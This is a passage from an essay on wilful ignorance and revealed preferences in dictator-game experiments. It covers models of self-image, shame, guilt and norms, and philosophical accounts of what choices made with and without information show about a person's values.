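Exley and Kessler compared different groups, so they couldn't tell whether the people who stayed ignorant with their own money at stake would also have done so without it. Tho Pesch and colleagues could, because the participants in their online experiment made decisions in three contexts:

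- **Self and charity.** They divided money between themselves and a charity, as described earlier, and 22.5 percent stayed ignorant.
- **Two charities, with a trade-off.** One option was fairer and the other gave more in total. Here 20.4 percent stayed ignorant.
- **Two charities, no trade-off.** One charity's payment was fixed, and one option gave the other charity more. Here 13.5 percent stayed ignorant.

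Two-thirds of participants looked at the information every time. The situations in which the others stayed ignorant suggest a motive. The table breaks down the cases where participants stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake.

| What the person did in the other decisions | Most likely motive | Share of ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Looked in both charity contexts, and was generous when informed but selfish when ignorance was possible | Image | 21% |
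| Looked in both charity contexts, and was selfish either way | Indifference, or avoiding guilt | about 18% |
| Stayed ignorant with two charities only if there was a trade-off | Trade-off aversion | 19% |
| Stayed ignorant in every context | Inattention | 33% |
| Anything else | Unclear | about 9% |

By this count, image explains about a fifth of the ignorance, which is similar to Exley and Kessler's estimates. But when Tho Pesch and colleagues applied the simpler comparison to the same people, ignorance fell only from 22.5 to 20.4 percent once participants' own money was no longer at stake, which attributes just 9 percent of the ignorance to image. This estimate is lower because some participants looked when choosing between charities but not when their own money was involved, while others did the reverse, and the two groups offset each other in the totals.

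The people who did the reverse made up 16 percent of those who stayed ignorant at least once, and they scored higher than the likely excuse-seekers on measures of generosity and honesty. Tho Pesch and colleagues suggest that they may have cared about both charities and preferred to let chance decide between fairness and the larger total. If so, they showed trade-off aversion along with strong concern for others.

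Chance may also have put some people in the wrong row. Each person decided only once in each context whether to look, so someone who clicks carelessly might happen to skip the information only when their own money was at stake. Conversely, someone who avoids the information in every context out of habit may still be glad of the excuse when it's worth money to them. The 21 percent is therefore the share of people whose choices fit the pattern, which may differ from the share who wanted an excuse.

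Personality questionnaires give some support to the image account. The 17 percent of participants who were generous only when they had to know the consequences scored between the always generous and the always selfish on both proneness to guilt and Social Value Orientation, a measure of how people weigh their own payoffs against others'. We would expect this of people who care enough about others to want an excuse for being selfish, but not enough to be generous when they have one. They were no more afraid of other people's disapproval than anyone else, so if they were protecting an image, it was probably their self-image.

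The questionnaire results also suggest that inattention may be related to people's values. In the context with no trade-off, where looking could only help a charity, the people who didn't look scored lower on Social Value Orientation, honesty and guilt. They had no selfish reason to stay ignorant, so perhaps they paid less attention because they cared less. If so, the people who look would be more generous than average even if nobody avoided the information to have an excuse, and differences in attention could explain some of the 7-point gap in the meta-analysis.

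### When confusion is useful

Other experiments suggest that whether people avoid information depends on what they stand to gain by avoiding it. Momsen and Ohndorf (2022), in *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, had 376 participants, mostly students, make 24 decisions between options that differed in what they paid and how much they contributed to carbon offsets. Some participants decided alone, as purchasers, and others voted in groups of three or eleven. When everyone could see the contributions, selfishness varied across these settings, and people voting in large groups, for example, were less selfish than those in small ones. When people had to click to see the contributions, at a nominal cost that could not reduce their earnings, these differences disappeared.

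If inattention made 40 percent of people in every setting miss the information and choose selfishly, the differences between settings would shrink by 40 percent but not vanish. For them to vanish, more people must have stayed ignorant in the settings where informed people chose the greener option most often. Each setting had fewer than 50 people in each version, so small remaining differences could have gone unnoticed. Still, the pattern fits people avoiding information when it would have led them to give something up.

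*Information avoidance* (Momsen and Ohndorf, 2023) later tried to separate motivated from unmotivated ignorance directly. Participants chose between options that combined a payment to themselves with a donation to the Red Cross's Covid fund. Depending on the group, the experimenters hid the payment, the donation, both or neither, and participants could reveal whatever was hidden. The experiment found both kinds of ignorance. This is compatible with the results of Exley and Kessler, who also found some ignorance caused by image and a lot that was not.

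Confusion can serve as an excuse for selfishness. In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2024) used three sets of experiments to test whether people make more mistakes when a mistake would justify keeping money. In a working-paper version covering 5,432 participants, people made addition errors when these helped to justify selfishness, but not when there was nothing selfish to justify. Selfish motives could also strengthen or weaken two biases, correlation neglect (treating overlapping pieces of information as if they were independent) and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it). In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister reproduced all the results from the original data and code, though they criticised the code as poorly documented.

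Convenient mistakes should disappear when the chooser has nothing to gain, as they did in the addition task. But 41 to 56 percent of people stayed ignorant in the control version of the hidden-information game, where none of the money was theirs. Their apparent inattention therefore doesn't look like a convenient mistake, so it doesn't support the image account. The 14 to 34 percent attributed to image already includes any confusion that people adopted only to keep money for themselves.

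Motivated errors matter more for judging an individual. If someone keeps the $6 and says they didn't notice the button, their explanation may be true, or they may have had a reason not to notice. Half of people also miss the button when they have nothing to gain, so the innocent explanation is plausible, but it may not be true of this person.

### Avoiding one's own payoff

A few people seem to avoid information to be more generous. Grossman and Hua describe experiments by Moradi and by Kandul and Ritov in which some participants chose not to learn what they would earn themselves. Someone who values helping but knows that an extra dollar would tempt them can avoid the temptation by not finding out which option pays it.

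*Selective ignorance* (2026) reports two experiments with 500 participants in which the missing information was either the other person's payoff or the participant's own. People who avoided learning the other person's payoff chose less generously, and people who avoided learning their own chose more generously. In Momsen and Ohndorf's Covid experiment, Democratic voters tended towards the generous kind of avoidance and Republican voters towards the self-serving kind.

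People who avoid learning their own payoff tend to be more generous, but this doesn't show that they were resisting temptation, for the same reason that selfish choices by uninformed people don't show that they were looking for an excuse. Suppose a dictator can see that one option gives the recipient $5 and the other gives $1, but not which option pays the dictator $6 and which pays $5. For a dictator who doesn't look, both options pay $5.50 on average, so anyone who cares even slightly about the recipient will choose the generous one.

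Indifference could also explain who looks. In this reversed game, dictators with a weight above 1/4 will choose the generous option regardless of which pays them more, so they have no reason to look. The same is true of selfish people when the other person's payoff is hidden. Only people with a lower weight would change their choice after looking. To show that someone is using ignorance to resist temptation, an experimenter would need evidence that they would have given in if they had looked. Grossman and Hua describe this kind of ignorance as rare and fragile because it often vanishes after small changes in the framing or the incentives.

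## Can one set of preferences explain both the generous and the selfish choice?

A single ranking can explain both the woman's gift on Monday and her detour on Tuesday if she cares about more than money. Suppose her first choice is to keep her money without refusing anyone, her second is to give, and her last is to refuse the man to his face. On Monday he had already held out the tin, so she could no longer keep her money without refusing him, and she gave. On Tuesday she still could, so she crossed the street.

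Explaining her choices this way keeps revealed preference but widens the range of things people can have preferences about. Such explanations are easy to give loosely, since there is always something else a person might care about. But several economists have written the extra concern as a formula, which makes it possible to predict what else the woman would do if they are right.

### Judging oneself by one's own choices

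People may not know how generous they are, and may look at their own behaviour to find out. This gives them a reason to act in ways that let them think well of themselves, which economists call self-signalling. Grossman and van der Weele built a model of wilful ignorance on this idea, adapting one that Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole published in 2006. The model in effect splits each person into one self who knows their motives and acts, and another who sees only the actions and draws conclusions from them. The second self could be the same person later, when they remember what they did but not why.

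Added to the simple formula from the dictator game, the idea looks like this:

utility = own payoff + a × the other person's payoff + m × (the a that the choice suggests)

Here m is the image weight, or how much the person cares about seeming to have a high a. What a choice suggests about someone's a depends on who else would make it. Taking the $6 looks bad if only selfish people take it, but reveals little if nearly everyone does. So the model needs an equilibrium, in which each choice suggests the average a of the people who make it, and everyone makes their best choice given what each choice suggests.

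Suppose there are 100 dictators with an image weight of 1. Ten are selfish (a = 0), 60 are in the middle (a = 0.20) and 30 are generous (a = 0.26). If they didn't care about their image, only the generous group would choose $5 each in the ordinary game, because only their a is above 1/4.

With image concern, the middle group can join them. If both groups choose $5 each, the average a of the people who do so is (60 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.26)/90 = 0.22. Only the selfish group takes the $6, so taking it suggests an a of 0. Choosing $5 each is better when

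5 + 5a + 0.22 > 6 + a + 0

which is true for any a above 0.195. That includes the middle group and excludes the selfish one, so 90 of the 100 dictators are fair.

Now suppose that the other person's payoffs are hidden, that only the generous group looks, and that the other 70 dictators stay ignorant and take the $6. Looking then suggests an a of 0.26, while staying ignorant suggests the average of the other two groups, 60 × 0.20/70 = 0.171. Nobody in this equilibrium takes the $6 after seeing that the other person will lose out, so there is no average for that choice. We assume that anyone who did so would seem completely selfish.

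For a person who would choose $5 each on seeing a conflict, looking is better than staying ignorant when

5.5 + 5a + 0.26 > 6 + 3a + 0.171

This is true for any a above about 0.206, which now excludes the middle group. The selfish group would take the $6 in both states, so the inequality does not apply to them, but they also do better by staying ignorant.

| | Selfish (a = 0) | Middle (a = 0.20) | Generous (a = 0.26) |
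|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dictators | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Utility from staying ignorant | 6.17 | 6.77 | 6.95 |
| Utility from looking | 6.13 | 6.76 | 7.06 |
| Choice when payoffs are known | $6 for self | $5 each | $5 each |
| Choice when payoffs are hidden | Stays ignorant | Stays ignorant | Looks |

The share who choose $5 each when interests conflict falls from 90 to 30 percent, though nobody's preferences have changed. In the ordinary game, a dictator in the middle group who took the $6 would be grouped with the selfish. When the payoffs are hidden, they can take the $6 without looking, and most of the others who do so are also in the middle group. Choosing not to look lowers their self-regard, but by less than knowingly taking the money would.

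If a dictator in the middle group did look and saw a conflict, they would choose $5 each, which gives them 6.26, compared with 6.20 for taking the money. So they can truthfully tell themselves that they would have been fair if they had known. Grossman and van der Weele find the same for people just below the cut-off in their model. These people avoid looking because they expect concern for their image to make them give up more than they want to.

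People in the middle group value a dollar for the other person at only 20 cents, but an observer who ignored image would infer from their choice of $5 each in the ordinary game that they value it at more than 25. When they then stay ignorant, they look the same as people who would not give up a cent, although they would pay up to 80 cents for the other person to receive $4.

### How much the example depends on its numbers

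The example shows only that such preferences can produce both choices. Sixty of the 100 dictators have an a between the cut-offs of 0.195 and 0.206, which would be very unlikely in a real population. The result also depends on how people would judge someone who looked and then took the $6. If they would infer an a above about 0.08, the middle group would look and, if necessary, take the money. Grossman and van der Weele defend the harsher judgement by arguing that completely selfish people might look out of curiosity.

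A more serious problem is that the same 100 dictators could behave differently. If the middle group took the $6 in the ordinary game, taking it would suggest an a of 0.171, and the middle group would no longer have enough reason to be fair, so only 30 dictators would choose $5 each. When the payoffs are hidden, if everyone thought that only a selfish person would stay ignorant, all 100 would look, and 90 would choose $5 each if they saw a conflict. So these preferences also allow generosity to rise from 30 to 90 percent when people can stay ignorant, the opposite of what happened in the experiments.

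Grossman and van der Weele avoid some of this ambiguity by assuming that altruism is distributed continuously across people. But their model still has a second equilibrium, in which people who care about their image don't stay ignorant, and they say that which equilibrium occurs is an empirical question.

The completely selfish people in Grossman and van der Weele's model also differ from those in the example, because they don't care about their image. They don't need an excuse, so some of them look out of curiosity. This makes looking a weaker sign of generosity, so more of the people in the middle stay ignorant. As a result, more people in the model can stay ignorant than would have chosen selfishly with the payoffs in view, as happened in the 2007 experiment.

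All of this assumes that people judge their own excuses accurately. Bénabou and Henkel point to evidence that people are partly naive about their excuses. Someone who later remembers only that they didn't know will think better of themselves than they would in the equilibrium, so ignorance could protect their self-image even if most people who choose it are selfish.

Concern for self-image can also make a caring person look callous. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment in which German students could trigger a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer by clicking on the statement "I support the destruction of the environment". The students understood that the click was anonymous and had no other effect, but 40 percent refused. Judged by the outcome alone, those who refused preferred the charity to get nothing. Much more likely, they did not want to be someone who would endorse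 that statement, although a dislike of saying false things would also explain their refusal.

### The cost of having a better option

Self-signalling depends on what other people would do. In another approach, a person's own options are enough to explain why they would avoid a choice. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, gave people preferences over menus, meaning the sets of options from which they will later choose. Someone may want a vegetarian lunch in the morning but crave a hamburger by noon, so they would rather go to a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. The value of a menu A is

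U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y can each be any option on the menu. Here u is how the person ranks the options when they can commit to one in advance, and v is how tempting each option is at the time. They choose the option with the highest u + v. Then they bear a cost equal to the difference between the v of the most tempting option and the v of the one they chose.

Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian meal and 6 for the hamburger, and v is 0 for the meal and 3 for the hamburger. With both on the menu, the diner chooses the vegetarian meal, because u + v is 10 for the meal and 9 for the hamburger. But resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 3, to 7, compared with 10 for a menu without the hamburger. If v were 5 for the hamburger, the diner would give in, and the menu's value would be 6, the same as if it had only the hamburger.

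David Dillenberger and Philipp Sadowski used a similar structure in 2012 to model shame. In their version, the fair option causes the trouble, because a person feels ashamed to choose selfishly when they could have chosen something fairer. Bénabou and Henkel describe such a person as someone who does not want to give but fears being tempted into it.

The hidden-information game shows how this could work. Let u be own payoff plus a times the other person's payoff, and let v be k times the other person's payoff, where k is the strength of the shame. When the payoffs are visible, the dictator chooses $5 each if a + k is above 1/4. When they are hidden, both options give the other person the same amount on average, so neither is more shameful. For a dictator who would be fair on seeing a conflict, looking is worth 5.5 + 5a and not looking is worth 6 + 3a, the same values as without shame. Looking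 is therefore worthwhile only if a alone is above 1/4.

A dictator with an a of 0.20 and a k of 0.10 will therefore be fair when the payoffs are in view, but will pay up to 10 cents to avoid seeing them. The middle group in the self-signalling example made the same two choices, but here the choices don't depend on what anyone would conclude from them.

Shame can also explain why people paid $1 to leave a dictator game, but not if shame depends only on the menu. The menu was the same in the private version, where almost nobody left, so the shame must have depended on what the recipient would know. That kind of shame does not easily explain the hidden-information game. The recipient there does not learn whether the dictator looked, so a dictator who feels shame only in front of the recipient gains little by not looking.

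Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also requires a condition called set betweenness, which means that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, a menu combining the two can't be better than A or worse than B. Suppose someone would most like to be given $6 with $1 for the other person, would next like $5 each, and would least like to have to choose between them. The formula rules out this ranking because shame can make having the choice worse than simply getting the $6, but not worse than getting $5 each, which the person could always choose without feeling shame. Someone with strong trade-off aversion could easily have this ranking, because they dislike choosing itself. An experimenter could therefore tell the two motives apart by asking people to rank the three menus.

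In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that set betweenness also rules out plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer had already described some of these. For example, temptations might add up, so that a long menu is harder to resist than the most tempting item on it. Gul and Pesendorfer deliberately excluded such cases to stay close to the standard theory.

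### Guilt and the recipient's expectations

People may also be generous because they don't want to let someone down. In the simplest version of a model by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg, a person's utility is

own payoff − G × (the amount by which the other person gets less than they expected)

where G is the person's sensitivity to guilt. Someone who gives the other person at least as much as they expected feels no guilt.

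This fits the woman's behaviour on the street, since the man with the tin expects something from her only once he has seen her. It also fits the dictators who paid to leave, since a receiver who never hears of the game cannot be disappointed. But it cannot explain why 13 dictators gave money in the private version, where the receivers expected nothing either.

It also fails to explain why dictators choose not to look at the payoffs. Suppose a dictator believes that the recipient expects $3. When the payoffs are visible, taking the $6 leaves the recipient $2 short, so it is worth 6 − 2G. The fair option is worth 5, so the dictator chooses it if G is above ½. When the payoffs are hidden, taking the $6 leaves the recipient $2 short half the time, so it is worth 6 − G on average. Looking and then choosing fairly is worth 5.5 on average, which is better if G is above ½. So anyone who feels enough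 guilt to be fair when they know the payoffs also feels enough to look.

If recipients expect less in a game where dictators can stay ignorant, some dictators may no longer feel guilty enough to be fair, which could explain a fall in generosity. But those dictators would take the $6 whether or not they looked, so they would have no reason to pay to stay ignorant, as a few people do. To explain why those few pay, we would have to change the model so that people feel less guilt about harm they don't know they have caused.

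### Rules that apply only to what one knows

Kai Spiekermann and Arne Weiss proposed in 2016 that knowledge matters in this way for social norms. *Aversion to norm-breaking* (López-Pérez, 2008) had already modelled a dislike of breaking norms to explain why people cooperate against their own interests and punish those who treat others unkindly. Spiekermann and Weiss distinguish between complying with a norm in fact and complying with it given what one believes. A driver who has not seen the speed limit sign may be speeding, but has not knowingly broken a rule.

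Suppose the norm is not to take an extra dollar when it costs somebody else four, and breaking it costs a person N. If the norm applies only to what they know, then their utility is

own payoff − N if they knowingly break the norm

When they can see the payoffs, they choose $5 each if N is above 1. When the payoffs are hidden, they can take the $6 without knowingly breaking the norm, so not looking is worth $6 to them. Looking is worth only $5.50 on average, because it would oblige them to accept $5 half the time. They would therefore pay up to 50 cents not to look.

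If the norm applied to what actually happened, taking the $6 without looking would break it half the time, so that choice would be worth 6 − ½N on average. Anyone with N above 1 would then prefer to look, for the same reason a guilty person would. So aversion to breaking norms doesn't explain ignorance by itself. People avoid looking because they think the norm doesn't apply to those who don't know the outcome.

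In this model, people look at the payoffs only if they also care about the recipient or are curious, since looking can only create an obligation. A norm that people should find out whom they might harm would give them another reason to look, because staying ignorant would then break a norm too. People might think this norm applies when they have to click to hide the payoffs, but not when the payoffs are already hidden. This may be one reason so few of Grossman's dictators clicked to stay ignorant.

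The norm and self-signalling models both predict that some people will pay for ignorance, but they differ on whether it matters who else stays ignorant. In the self-signalling model, people protect their self-image. If only selfish people stayed ignorant, ignorance would suggest an a of 0, and the middle group in the earlier example would look. Convincing dictators that only selfish people stay ignorant should therefore make more of them look. In the norm model, this should make no difference, because dictators only want to avoid knowingly breaking a norm.

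### Honesty when one's own pay is uncertain

In all of these models, uncertainty gives people room to be selfish. *People Are More Moral in Uncertain Environments* (Chen and Zhong, 2025) reports a series of experiments in which it had the opposite effect. *A Comment on "People Are More Moral in Uncertain Environments"* (Feng and Huang, 2025) describes and repeats the main one, in which a participant privately picks one of six boxes. Each box holds a payment, for example 40 yuan in some boxes and nothing in the others. The experimenter then announces which box also holds a bonus of 4 yuan and asks which one the participant picked. Nobody can check the answer, so a participant who picked a different box can still get the bonus by lying.

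Lying added 4 yuan to whatever participants would have received, but it did not change their chance of getting the 40 yuan, because they did not know which boxes held it. Still, they lied less when the payments varied between boxes than when all six boxes held the same amount. In Feng and Huang's replication, with 120 students in Wuhan, the share who claimed to have picked the bonus box was about 18 percentage points lower when the payments varied.

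This pattern violates a basic principle of choice called dominance. Suppose someone would lie for 4 yuan if they were certain to get 40, and would also lie if they were certain to get nothing. Then they should also lie when they don't know which they will get, because they would prefer lying either way. More than half of the students in the replication were less likely to lie under uncertainty than in either certain case.

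None of the models of image, shame, guilt or norms explains this as it stands. Each can include an aversion to lying, but the lie, the gain and the person cheated are the same whether or not the other payment is certain, so that aversion should not change. Chen and Zhong suggest that uncertainty makes people anxious, and that they then act as if being good could bring them a better result. The effect was weaker when the uncertainty was about somebody else's payoff, which may be why the effect doesn't stop people from exploiting uncertainty in the hidden-information game.

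Feng and Huang then separated the choice students could lie about from the gamble. Another 121 students first picked one of six bricks, which determined the uncertain payment, and then picked a box for the bonus. Under uncertainty, 68.9 percent claimed to have picked the bonus box, compared with 69.9 percent under certainty. About 17 percent would have done so if everyone had been honest, so lying was common enough that uncertainty could have reduced it.

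The effect therefore seems to require that a single answer determine both whether a participant lies and whether they get lucky. Participants may feel that the box they really picked is the lucky one, or that lying about it is tempting fate. If so, it would be a mistake to explain their honesty by adding another moral preference, because they may value honesty no more than before and simply hold an odd belief about its consequences. Feng and Huang also suggest that people may consider two decisions together when both involve the same boxes, and separately otherwise.

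### Could any behaviour count against this?

If a person can care about anything, some set of preferences will fit whatever they do. We can say that the woman who crosses the street dislikes refusing people, but if she had stopped and refused, we could have said that she values frankness. Allowing more kinds of preferences therefore risks the circularity that Samuelson complained about. Tests of consistency have the same weakness, because two choices can contradict each other only if the options are the same, and someone can always describe the options in more detail until they differ.

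Self-signalling may look especially flexible. In the hidden-information game, looking is a good sign because generous people look. But Bénabou and Tirole also used self-signalling to explain taboos, where just considering the price of betraying a friend is a bad sign, so a good person refuses to ask. The theory fits both cases because what an act suggests about someone depends on what kind of person would do it. Unless there is independent evidence of who would, the theory can explain curiosity and the lack of it equally well.

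Each model also makes predictions about situations it was not designed for, and these can turn out to be false. Self-signalling implies that paying people to do good may backfire even in private, because the payment makes the act a weaker sign of generosity. Bénabou and Henkel describe a field experiment in China in which a mobile phone company offered customers cheap cinema tickets by text message and promised to donate to charity for each ticket sold. When the company offered only a discount or only a donation, making it larger increased sales. When it combined a discount with a moderate donation, raising the discount increased sales at first and then reduced them. The self-signalling model predicts this pattern, which would be very strange if customers cared only about films, money and the charity.

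Self-signalling also predicts that people who give partly to think well of themselves later will give more when they know that something will remind them of it. This prediction failed too. Joël van der Weele and Ferdinand von Siemens gave participants a bracelet after they had decided on a donation, and paid some of them a bonus for still having it intact two weeks later. These participants behaved no less selfishly than the others. Bénabou and Henkel suggest that people can defeat such reminders by reinterpreting what they did. A second experiment gives this some support, since participants who did badly in a push-up contest later changed their minds about how well push-ups measure fitness. But if self-signalling is compatible with reminders either working or failing, reminders do not test it.

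The objection is therefore right that no experiment could rule out every explanation based on preferences, but it is mostly wrong about the individual models. The gifts in the private dictator game are evidence against guilt as the only motive, and a person who would rather be given either outcome than choose between them would be evidence against the menu formula. Researchers can always add another term to account for such failures, but the new model is credible only if it also predicts something else.

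Experimenters can also make self-signalling explanations less flexible by measuring what people infer from a choice instead of assuming it. In Grossman and van der Weele's experiment, recipients rated the dictators. If ignorant dictators had been rated worse than knowing ones, ignorance could not have been protecting anyone's image in the way the model requires. Others have used different methods and also found that people are more lenient toward those who choose ignorance. In an experiment by Conrads and Irlenbusch, which Grossman and van der Weele cite, people could reject a proposed division of money, leaving both sides with nothing. They rejected unequal proposals less often when the proposer had chosen not to know what the other side would get.

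## Which choice, if either, shows what a person values?

Suppose Nadia plays both versions of the $6 game. When she can see all the payoffs, she chooses $5 each, giving up a dollar so a stranger gets four dollars more. A week later she can see only her own payoffs, and she takes the $6 without clicking to see the stranger's. Their interests conflict again, so the stranger gets $1. About one in eight participants in the experiment by tho Pesch and colleagues made a similar pair of choices.

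A model with a term for image, shame or norms can fit both choices, but that doesn't settle whether Nadia values the stranger's four dollars more than her own one dollar. Perhaps she never did and gave only because she felt she had to, or perhaps she did but avoided being reminded. She might care about both the stranger and how she looks, or she might have had no settled view until she had to choose. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have defended all four answers.

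### What was Nadia choosing between?

Nadia's choices contradict each other only if she thought she was choosing between the same things both times. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that we can infer a preference from a choice only if we know what the chooser believed. A man who wrongly thinks his favourite restaurant has closed will eat at another one, but that doesn't mean he likes the other one better. When Nadia took the $6 without looking, she believed that the stranger was equally likely to get $1 or $5 whatever she did, so her choice doesn't show that she prefers $6 for herself and $1 for the stranger to $5 each. If she noticed the button, her choice shows that she would rather take the $6 without knowing than find out first.

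Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter but argues that economists need to mention them only when describing the options. On this view, the man in the example was choosing among the restaurants he thought were open, and a preference can still be a pattern in choices like his. Hausman objects that an onlooker could then no longer tell just by watching what somebody had chosen. The disagreement makes little difference to Nadia's case, because on either view an observer has to find out whether she saw the button and what she expected to learn from it.

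The economist Amartya Sen raised a different problem in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). Both players in a prisoner's dilemma do better if each acts as though they cared about the other, so people may learn to act that way without caring. Nadia's choice of $5 each could be a habit of this kind. Sen also complained that economists who looked only at choices were neglecting the obvious alternative of talking to people.

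### Giving because she had to

Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many of their dictators were fair mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. The subtitle of their 2007 paper refers to "an illusory preference for fairness". Larson and Capra quote the 2007 paper's suggestion that the situation compels people to give "while not really valuing the corresponding outcome". The post on Marginal Revolution makes the stronger claim that people reveal their true preferences only when nobody can single them out for condemnation.

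Someone who is fair because she cares about the stranger's money has a reason to click. Nadia doesn't click, so something else must have made her generous when she could see the payoffs.

Some people care more about looking fair than about being fair. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Ockenfels and Werner in which 701 members of the public, recruited through a German newspaper's website, decided how much of either €1,000 or €3,000 to give away. Among people with €3,000, 7.6 percent gave exactly €500, which would have been an equal split of €1,000, when the recipient would not learn how much there had been to divide, compared with 2.6 percent when the recipient would. Because the givers always knew how much they had, this difference isolates the wish to look fair to the recipient, which changed the behaviour of only about one person in 20.

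Spiekermann objects to calling the preference for fairness illusory, because some people may sincerely follow a rule of fairness that applies only to what they know. A juror who convicts when sure and acquits when in doubt, for example, does not have an illusory preference for justice.

*Objective and subjective compliance* (Spiekermann and Weiss, 2016) shows how a person could exploit such a rule. An employer believes she ought to pay a departing employee a bonus if he worked well. She doesn't know whether he did, but can ask two of his clients. One is his friend, who will reply only if there is something good to report. The other dislikes him and will reply only if there is something bad. Both are honest but sometimes fail to answer.

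If the employer asks only the hostile client, she may get a bad report and save money. If she hears nothing, she pays roughly what she would have paid without asking. Asking the friend could only increase what she owes. She can therefore ask only the hostile client without ever breaking her rule. Spiekermann and Weiss found evidence of such selective questioning in a dictator game where some recipients deserved more than others. They conclude that people don't particularly like ignorance, since the same people will look for information when they expect it to reduce their obligations.

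This explains how Nadia could take the $6 and honestly think of herself as fair, but it doesn't show that she values what happens to the stranger. An employer who wanted good workers to get their bonuses would ask both clients. Spiekermann himself holds that people have a duty to seek out facts that are easy to get and could lead them to do more good. If Nadia accepted that duty, she would have to click.

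A better objection to treating the choice made with an excuse as the true one is that Nadia was under some pressure both times. Guilt pushed her towards giving when she could see the payoffs. When she couldn't, the extra dollar was tempting and she could take it without doing anything else. Removing guilt leaves temptation and laziness in place, so the result isn't what she would do free of all influence. And in the private dictator game, many students gave even though the receiver would never know it was a gift. These students may have been protecting their self-image, but if we explain every gift that way, no gift could count as evidence that the giver cares about somebody else.

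### What she would want if she knew

The economist John Harsanyi drew the opposite conclusion about choices made in ignorance. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which their behaviour shows, from their true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. By this test, Nadia's true preference seems to be for $5 each, because she chose it when she knew what was at stake.

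The philosopher Richard Brandt set a harder test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), where he called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Among the students who watched the film about pig farming, the change in diet disappeared within two weeks. Harsanyi's definition might favour what they ate in the first few days, when they remembered the film best. To apply Brandt's test, we would need to know whether watching the film repeatedly would put them off meat or whether they would get used to it.

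Harsanyi asked for clear thinking as well as facts. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, tested what happens when people stop to think. Participants made 36 choices about whether to give up 10 tokens to raise or lower another person's income. Some had to state what they thought was morally right before learning whether they would be a dictator or a recipient. They were 92 percent more willing to give up money, and their choices were 33 percent more polarised because they disagreed about what the money should achieve. When asked what was right, 47 percent favoured the largest total, 18 percent favoured equality, 18 percent put the worse-off person first and 14 percent thought it right to be selfish.

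Kurschilgen's model treats each choice as a weighted average of what pays the chooser most, what other people do and what the chooser thinks is right. For example, two people can each give away part of $10, and others usually give $2. The first thinks it right to give $5 and the second thinks it right to give nothing. If the three weights are equal, the first gives (0 + 2 + 5)/3 = $2.33 and the second gives (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = $0.67. If thinking about morality doubles the weight on what is right, they give $3 and $0.50. The average gift rises from $1.50 to $1.75, and the gap between the gifts grows from $1.67 to $2.50.

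Reflection may have helped Kurschilgen's participants act on their real values, or they may have been embarrassed to contradict a moral opinion they had stated minutes earlier. We can't infer from the model that a larger weight on morality is closer to their real values. The same doubt applies to Nadia, because learning what the stranger stands to lose also takes away her excuse.

### If she doesn't want to know

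The usual argument for relying on informed preferences is that people themselves want the information. Someone about to drink from a poisoned well, for example, would want to be warned. But Nadia may have avoided the information because she knew what she would do with it, so her ignorance isn't that kind of mistake.

Peter Railton's version of the theory deals with this better than Harsanyi's. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to pursue in their actual situation. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed and rational Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

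Suppose the real Nadia could get advice from a version of herself who knows both payoffs and understands her own reactions perfectly. The advisor might tell her to click, because she would regret having cost a stranger four dollars to gain one. Or the advisor might tell her not to, because she would only end up paying to get rid of a guilty feeling that she considers pointless. So theories of informed preference can still apply to a person who doesn't want the information, but they no longer guarantee that the informed choice better shows what she values. Railton was also defining what is good for a person, and Nadia might value something that does her no good.

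Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a way to ask the question about Nadia as she is, without imagining a perfect adviser. Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A drug addict may crave a drug and also wish that the craving did not control him. If he gives in, he acts on a desire he would rather not act on. Nadia may feel the same about her desire for the extra dollar, in which case she identifies with her generous choice. But if she sees her guilt as a leftover from a strict upbringing, she may wish that it did not lead her to choose generously.

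Critics of Frankfurt asked why a desire about a desire should have more authority than the desire itself. This question is more pressing in Nadia's case because thinking of oneself as wanting to be generous is pleasant and requires no sacrifice. If she avoids information to protect her self-image, we should expect her to endorse generosity warmly and keep the $6. Her endorsement would be better evidence if she gave something up for it, for example by paying to make sure she would see the payoffs next time.

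### Caring about the stranger and about herself

Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) suggests how both choices could be genuine. It distinguishes sympathy, where another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, where you are ready to act against that suffering whether or not it affects how you feel. For example, if hearing about torture makes you sick, you feel sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and want to do something about it, you have a commitment.

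These motives have opposite effects on whether a person wants to know. Someone moved only by sympathy can feel better by helping or by not finding out, and not finding out may mean giving up less. Someone with a commitment gains nothing from not knowing, because the stranger is just as badly off either way. Sen called sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because sympathetic people are partly looking after their own feelings. Nadia could therefore be upset by what happens to the stranger and still prefer not to hear about it.

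On this account, Nadia values the stranger's money to some degree, and the question is how much. She may be like the middle group in the self-signalling example, who cared about the stranger but would not have been fair without some concern for their image. I think this is the most plausible account of people who behave like Nadia, partly because it allows both choices to be sincere.

Hausman would not divide her motives this way, because he takes a preference to be a person's overall ranking of the options, counting everything that matters to them, including commitment and the dislike of guilt. That definition is useful for predicting what Nadia will do, but we can't use it to tell whether she gave up the dollar for the stranger's sake or for her own peace of mind, since her overall ranking would be the same either way.

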